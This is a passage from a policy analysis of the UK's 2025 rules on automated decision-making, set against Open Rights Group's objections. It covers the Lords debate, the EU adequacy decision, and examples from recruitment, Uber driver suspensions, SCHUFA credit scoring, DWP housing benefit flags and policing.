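The first of these was a more practical version of ORG's demand, because it extended the safeguards but not the old prohibition. Vallance's objection was fair because "predominantly" is vague, but so is "meaningful", the word the government had chosen to rely on.

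The refusal to set a standard for reviewers was harder to justify. ICO guidance does not bind a court, and Baroness Jones had proposed a similar standard when Labour was in opposition. Public Law Project recalled that her amendment to the previous government's data bill would have required a reviewer with "the necessary competence, training, authority to alter the decision". Vallance conceded that the transparency records were not yet good enough. Freeman had found that one of them, for an object-detection trial in Cambridgeshire, gave only the supplier's own test result, an average precision of 43.5%.

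None of these four proposals went to a vote. The only vote on clause 80 that evening was on another amendment from Camrose, which would have required AI used in automated decisions to have "due regard" to five principles, including safety, fairness and the ability to contest decisions. Vallance said separate principles for AI would cause confusion, because data protection law already applied its own principles to every technology. The Lords rejected the amendment by 112 votes to 79. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists 70 Conservatives in favour, 109 Labour peers against and no Liberal Democrats on either side. Clement-Jones had doubted that the principles belonged in this bill.

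Clement-Jones also moved to delete clause 80, as ORG had recommended, to obtain assurances rather than force a vote. Vallance promised that the government would require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and solely automated decisions. Clement-Jones withdrew the amendment but still called the clause "probably the weakest link in the Bill".

Three MPs raised the loss of the restriction at the Commons second reading on 12 February 2025. According to Public Law Project, the minister responded by citing the new wording on meaningful human involvement and did not address the loss itself. Public Law Project asked the bill committee to extend the remaining restriction, which covered only significant decisions using special category data, to all significant decisions. The Act kept the narrower version.

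### The EU adequacy decision

ORG also warned that the bill could disrupt trade with the EU. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to the UK because the European Commission has decided that UK law protects them to an "essentially equivalent" standard. Without this adequacy decision, European businesses would need special contracts or other legal arrangements to send personal data to the UK. Delli Santi argued that the bill would "open the door" to a challenge in the EU's Court of Justice. Using figures from a 2020 study by the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, Delli Santi also argued that losing adequacy would cost the UK £1 billion to £1.6 billion, with compliance costs of at least £10,000 for a small business.

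DSIT also estimated the cost of the risk, at a one-off £190 million to £460 million for new contracts and a further £210 million to £420 million a year in lost exports. ORG's range, which covers only legal and compliance costs, is more than double DSIT's estimate for contracts. With lost exports included, DSIT's total would reach a similar size within about four years. DSIT did not estimate how likely the loss was, and it left the cost out of the Act's £10.6 billion net benefit.

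Clement-Jones asked the government to assess the Act's effect on adequacy before the EU made its decision. Vallance replied that ministers had designed the bill with adequacy in mind and that officials were already helping the Commission with its review. Camrose thought losing adequacy would be close to "catastrophic" for many businesses, but feared a public assessment would weaken the UK's negotiating position.

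The Commission extended the existing decisions by six months so it could examine the new Act. On 19 December 2025 it renewed them until 27 December 2031, as it announced in *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025). It concluded that UK law, including the Act's changes, still offered essentially equivalent protection. This supports the government's claim that it had kept standards high, although the Commission judged UK data protection as a whole, not Articles 22A to 22D alone.

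The court challenge that ORG described is still possible despite the renewal. The Court of Justice has twice struck down Commission decisions that allowed data to flow to the United States. UEA Law School notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, listed the UK's new rules on automated decisions among the changes that needed close monitoring. After four years, the Commission and representatives of the board will review how the adequacy decisions are working.

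## What recruitment, credit, welfare and policing show about the dispute

Open Rights Group (ORG) argued for Article 22 using examples from recruitment, platform work, credit and welfare. It also runs a separate campaign about policing. The examples do not all support the same conclusion, because in some the decision was fully automated and in others a person acted on a machine's output.

### Recruitment: is human involvement real?

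In the briefings to Parliament, delli Santi cited a 2024 audit in which the ICO found that employers increasingly used AI to find candidates, summarise CVs and score applicants. That audit focused on the companies that develop the tools. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, looked at the employers, more than 30 of whom spoke to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026.

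Most of these employers believed that their software only supported decisions. It gave each candidate a "fit" score, and a hiring manager used the scores to choose who went through to the next stage. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the study, reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' results or answers. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked the button.

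Two people who apply for the same job can therefore have different rights. The red candidate is entitled to the four safeguards in Article 22C, but the green candidate is not, because the manager read that application properly. The red candidate is unlikely to know this, because an employer that thinks a person made the decision will not mention the safeguards.

Employers buy these tools to save labour, so they are unlikely to review every candidate carefully. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending five minutes on each application would take a recruiter more than 800 hours.

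The study supports ORG's doubts about human involvement, but it does not show a gap in the new law, because Article 22C already covers the red candidates. The employers had not set up the safeguards because they had misclassified their decisions, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. If the safeguards also covered partly automated decisions, as ORG's wider demand implied, employers would not have to work out which candidates had received enough human attention.

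The study also weakens ORG's claim that Article 22 was "highly effective". The ICO gathered all its evidence before the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, so many of these employers were probably making decisions that Article 22 restricted, without realising it. That fits the government's complaint that organisations rarely applied the article as Parliament intended.

The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them or examine what happened to candidates. The study therefore cannot show how many people the software wrongly rejected or how common the problem is across the economy. The ICO does cite a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

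Lawmakers elsewhere also rely on people to correct machines. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed such laws and policies and found that 12 of the 19 that restricted solely automated decisions gave people a right to human intervention afterwards. One difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that Article 22 has so far overlooked this bias. On its reading of EU law, a decision may be solely automated even if the company has met the AI Act's requirements for human oversight and warned its reviewers about the bias. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study had also received training.

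### Uber: what counts as proof of human involvement?

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case about four drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Delli Santi and Open Rights Group's *ADM joint letter* (2024) cited the ruling. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told the court that software detected possible fraud and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal rules required them to consider other facts besides the software's findings.

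The court accepted that there was human involvement in only one of the four cases, in which Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. In the other three, Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. The court said the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer. The lower court had accepted Uber's account of the reviews. The appeal court also rejected Uber's argument that it could withhold an explanation because its fraud checks were trade secrets.

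A UK court could use much the same reasoning to decide whether human involvement was "meaningful", although the Dutch ruling does not bind it. A company that produced only a written procedure and the names of two reviewers might fail the test. In Amsterdam, failing it meant that Uber had infringed Article 22, whereas under the UK's new rules the company would only have to provide the safeguards.

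In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April ruling in the drivers' favour and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber also had to pay €4,000 for each additional day it did not comply.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator, confirms the amount and gives the grounds. Without human involvement, Uber had suspended drivers over suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed others over low customer ratings. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

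Uber disputes the findings and plans to appeal. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The conduct dated from 2018 to 2022, so even a regulator willing to impose the second-largest fine in the GDPR's history took years to act. The fine does not compensate the drivers, for whom a Swiss digital rights group is preparing a class action.

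The case shows more clearly than most of ORG's examples what the UK gave up. The Dutch authority objected to the lack of human involvement itself. In the UK, a platform with a lawful basis may now let software suspend a driver if the safeguards are in place. Uber says it provided human reviews and ways to dispute suspensions. If these measures met the standard of Article 22C, a UK regulator might find nothing wrong with similar suspensions today, although a driver would still lose income while waiting for a review.

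### Credit: where is the decision made, and what must be explained?

Delli Santi's other European example was the SCHUFA case, C-634/21. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency gave general information but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision, so the rules on automated decisions did not apply to SCHUFA.

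The EU's Court of Justice disagreed and held that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise an applicant could be left unprotected, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

Delli Santi wrote that Article 22 had protected people from being "unfairly disadvantaged by their credit scoring", citing this case. The ruling was narrower than that and stopped credit agencies from avoiding Article 22 merely because somebody else sent the refusal. The court did not find that the score was wrong or that the bank should have made the loan, and it left a German court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

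The ruling does not bind UK courts, and the wording of Article 22A is open to interpretation. An applicant could argue that the score is a decision and that no person was involved in producing it. The agency could answer that the only decision is the refusal of the loan, in which a bank employee was meaningfully involved. If the court agreed with the applicant, the agency would have to provide the safeguards; otherwise, Articles 22A to 22D would not apply.

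*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that UK law now allows most consumer credit predictions by default, so even a win would give the applicant less than Article 22 did.

The applicant could still get an explanation. According to *Unequal Uncertainty*, the Court of Justice has since clarified that the EU's right of access requires information complete and specific enough for the person to check that the decision was accurate and see how the method led to the result. A statement that the agency "considers payment history" would hardly do this. If the agency identified a missed payment in March as the main reason for a low score, the applicant could check whether the payment had been late.

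According to *Unequal Uncertainty*, the 2025 Act limited the UK's version of the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" to decisions covered by Article 22C. If a loan officer properly considers a credit score before refusing an applicant, the applicant therefore cannot use this right to find out how the agency calculated the score. This supports ORG's case for covering partly automated decisions.

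### Welfare: what if an official acts on a flag?

Delli Santi told Parliament that algorithms at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had "falsely flagged 200.000 people for fraudulent activity". The figure comes from The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), which was about housing benefit, a payment that helps people on low incomes with their rent. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the data from the DWP after the algorithm had been in use for three years, according to its *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). In a pilot, about two thirds of the "high risk" claims that officials reviewed were for the wrong amount, but in real use about two thirds were correct. Big Brother Watch put the cost of the unnecessary checks at about £4.4 million.

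The DWP's figures for the first 18 months, in *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2024* (2023), fit this account. The last column below is calculated from the DWP's rounded percentages.

| Period | Full case reviews | Benefit changed | Benefit unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 to March 2021 | 88,800 | 34% | about 58,600 |
| April 2021 to March 2022 | 177,000 | 37% | about 111,500 |

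By March 2022, about 170,000 reviews, or 64% of the total, had changed nothing. It is plausible that this number passed 200,000 after three years. The 64% covers only claims that councils reviewed, so it does not mean that the model wrongly flags most people on housing benefit.

The phrase "fraudulent activity" is too strong, because Runnymede Borough Council tells claimants in *Housing benefit accuracy* that the model predicts how likely they are to have had a change of circumstances. Someone who forgot to report a pay rise could receive a high score without having committed fraud. In both periods, 9% of reviews found that the claimant had been underpaid, so some people gained from the checks.

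The DWP's model ranked claims by risk, and councils selected the highest-scoring ones on their lists, asked claimants for information and reviewed their entitlement. The DWP made the reviews mandatory, and the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Waltham Forest (24 005 267)* confirms that councils had to carry them out. Because a person decided what happened to the benefit, most decisions to change or stop payments were probably only partly automated, and so outside Article 22. The 200,000 figure supports ORG's proposal to extend the right but does not show that the existing right protected these claimants.

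The reviews also provide some evidence that people can correct a machine. Council staff left the benefit unchanged in most of the cases the model had ranked as high risk. Unlike the hiring manager who glanced at candidates marked red, they had new information from the claimant to compare with the model's ranking. But claimants had to supply that information, and failing to do so could be costly.

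Local Government Lawyer's *Council agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit after unlawful termination* describes a Wandsworth claimant who lost her benefit after she did not provide documents the council had requested, and who built up more than £20,000 in rent arrears. Her representative suspected that the DWP's model had prompted the review, but this was not established. If the model did prompt the review, human involvement did not prevent the harm. An explanation of why the council had selected her claim might have helped her challenge the review earlier.

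One could object that the flag itself was a decision, as the credit score was in the SCHUFA case. A Dutch court considered a similar question about SyRI, a government system that produced reports on people at risk of committing welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court accepted that a risk report significantly affected the person it named, even though it had no legal effect. The court did not decide whether Article 22 applied, because it judged the legislation under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. A UK claimant could make the same argument about a DWP flag, but being asked to fill in a form is a less significant effect than being entered in a register of suspected fraudsters.

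ORG has raised similar concerns about immigration. *Automated Discrimination*, a report for ORG published in October (Chiusi, 2026), draws on Home Office documents and expert interviews to describe Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool for prioritising and assessing cases. Chiusi calls it "opaque" and writes that officials often cite national security when they refuse requests for information about their systems. If an official really considers each case that the tool selects, Articles 22A to 22D do not cover the resulting decision, and Article 22 would not have covered it either. Chiusi proposes a public register of government AI tools and strict rules for high-risk systems before they are used. These measures would apply whoever made the final decision.

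### Policing: are safeguards enough?

The police have their own rules on automated decisions, in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. Before February 2026, a force could make a solely automated significant decision only if a law required or authorised it. Now a force can generally make one if it provides safeguards.

- **Section 50A** defines the terms. The test of meaningful human involvement matches the one in Article 22A, but a decision is significant only if its effect is adverse.
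- **Section 50B** restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data. The person must have given explicit consent, or a law must require or authorise the decision.
- **Section 50C** requires the same four safeguards as Article 22C.
- **Section 50D** gives ministers much the same powers as Article 22D.

A police force may withhold all four safeguards only if it needs to for a reason listed in the Act, such as protecting an investigation, preventing crime, or safeguarding national security or other people's rights. It must also reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and a person must take a meaningful part in that reconsideration.

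Suppose software adds a car to a list of vehicles that officers should stop, and telling the driver would alert a gang under investigation. The force can keep the decision secret if an officer reviews it promptly. The officer may notice the software misread a number plate, but a driver who bought the car from a suspect last week cannot explain this to the officer, because the driver does not know the list exists.

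ORG objected to these rules before Parliament passed them. Its programme manager Sara Chitesko signed a joint letter to the Home Secretary and the Technology Secretary on 2 April 2025, along with 25 other organisations and five academics. EFF's *Law enforcement use of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reproduces the letter. The signatories warned that police could make automated decisions using postcodes, regional accents or inferred emotions. Such data may not count as sensitive, but a postcode can be a proxy for race.

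That warning identifies a weakness in section 50B, which restricts decisions based on ethnicity but may not restrict those based on data closely linked to it. The signatories also feared that police would interpret "authorised by law" broadly, as they said seven forces had done to justify live facial recognition. But the old law contained the same phrase, so the problem predates the 2025 Act.

The signatories were wrong to suggest that a police force could disregard the safeguards merely by deciding that doing so would protect public or national security. They did not mention that a person must then reconsider the decision. Their concern about secrecy was better founded, because someone who never learns of a decision cannot correct the information behind it or take the force to court.

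Several of the letter's examples would probably have fallen outside both the old and new rules. HART, a tool that predicted reoffending partly from postcodes, informed charging decisions, but officers made them. PredPol helped forces choose which areas to patrol, which is not in itself a decision about a particular person. With facial recognition, an officer normally decides whether to stop someone the system has matched.

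Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime* goes beyond safeguards and calls for a ban on "crime-predicting" police technology and a moratorium on policing technology that amplifies "systemic oppression". Its main argument is that if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they record more offences there, and software that learns from those records predicts more crime in the same place. Human review does little to correct this bias, because an officer who checks the prediction against the same records may find that it matches them perfectly.

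This is a good reason not to rely on individual safeguards, but it does not settle whether a ban is better. Without the software, officers would still have to decide where to patrol, and they might use the same records less consistently. Forces can also test software for bias before using it. ORG's case for a ban is strongest for predictions about named individuals, who may face police action for something they have not done.

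In May 2025 ORG criticised a government project to predict which people were most likely to kill, using sensitive data on hundreds of thousands of people. The Ministry of Justice had said the project was for research only. If so, it made no decisions about anyone, and sections 50A to 50D would apply only if a police force or another criminal justice body began to act on the predictions without meaningful human involvement. A ban could stop such a system before anyone used it.
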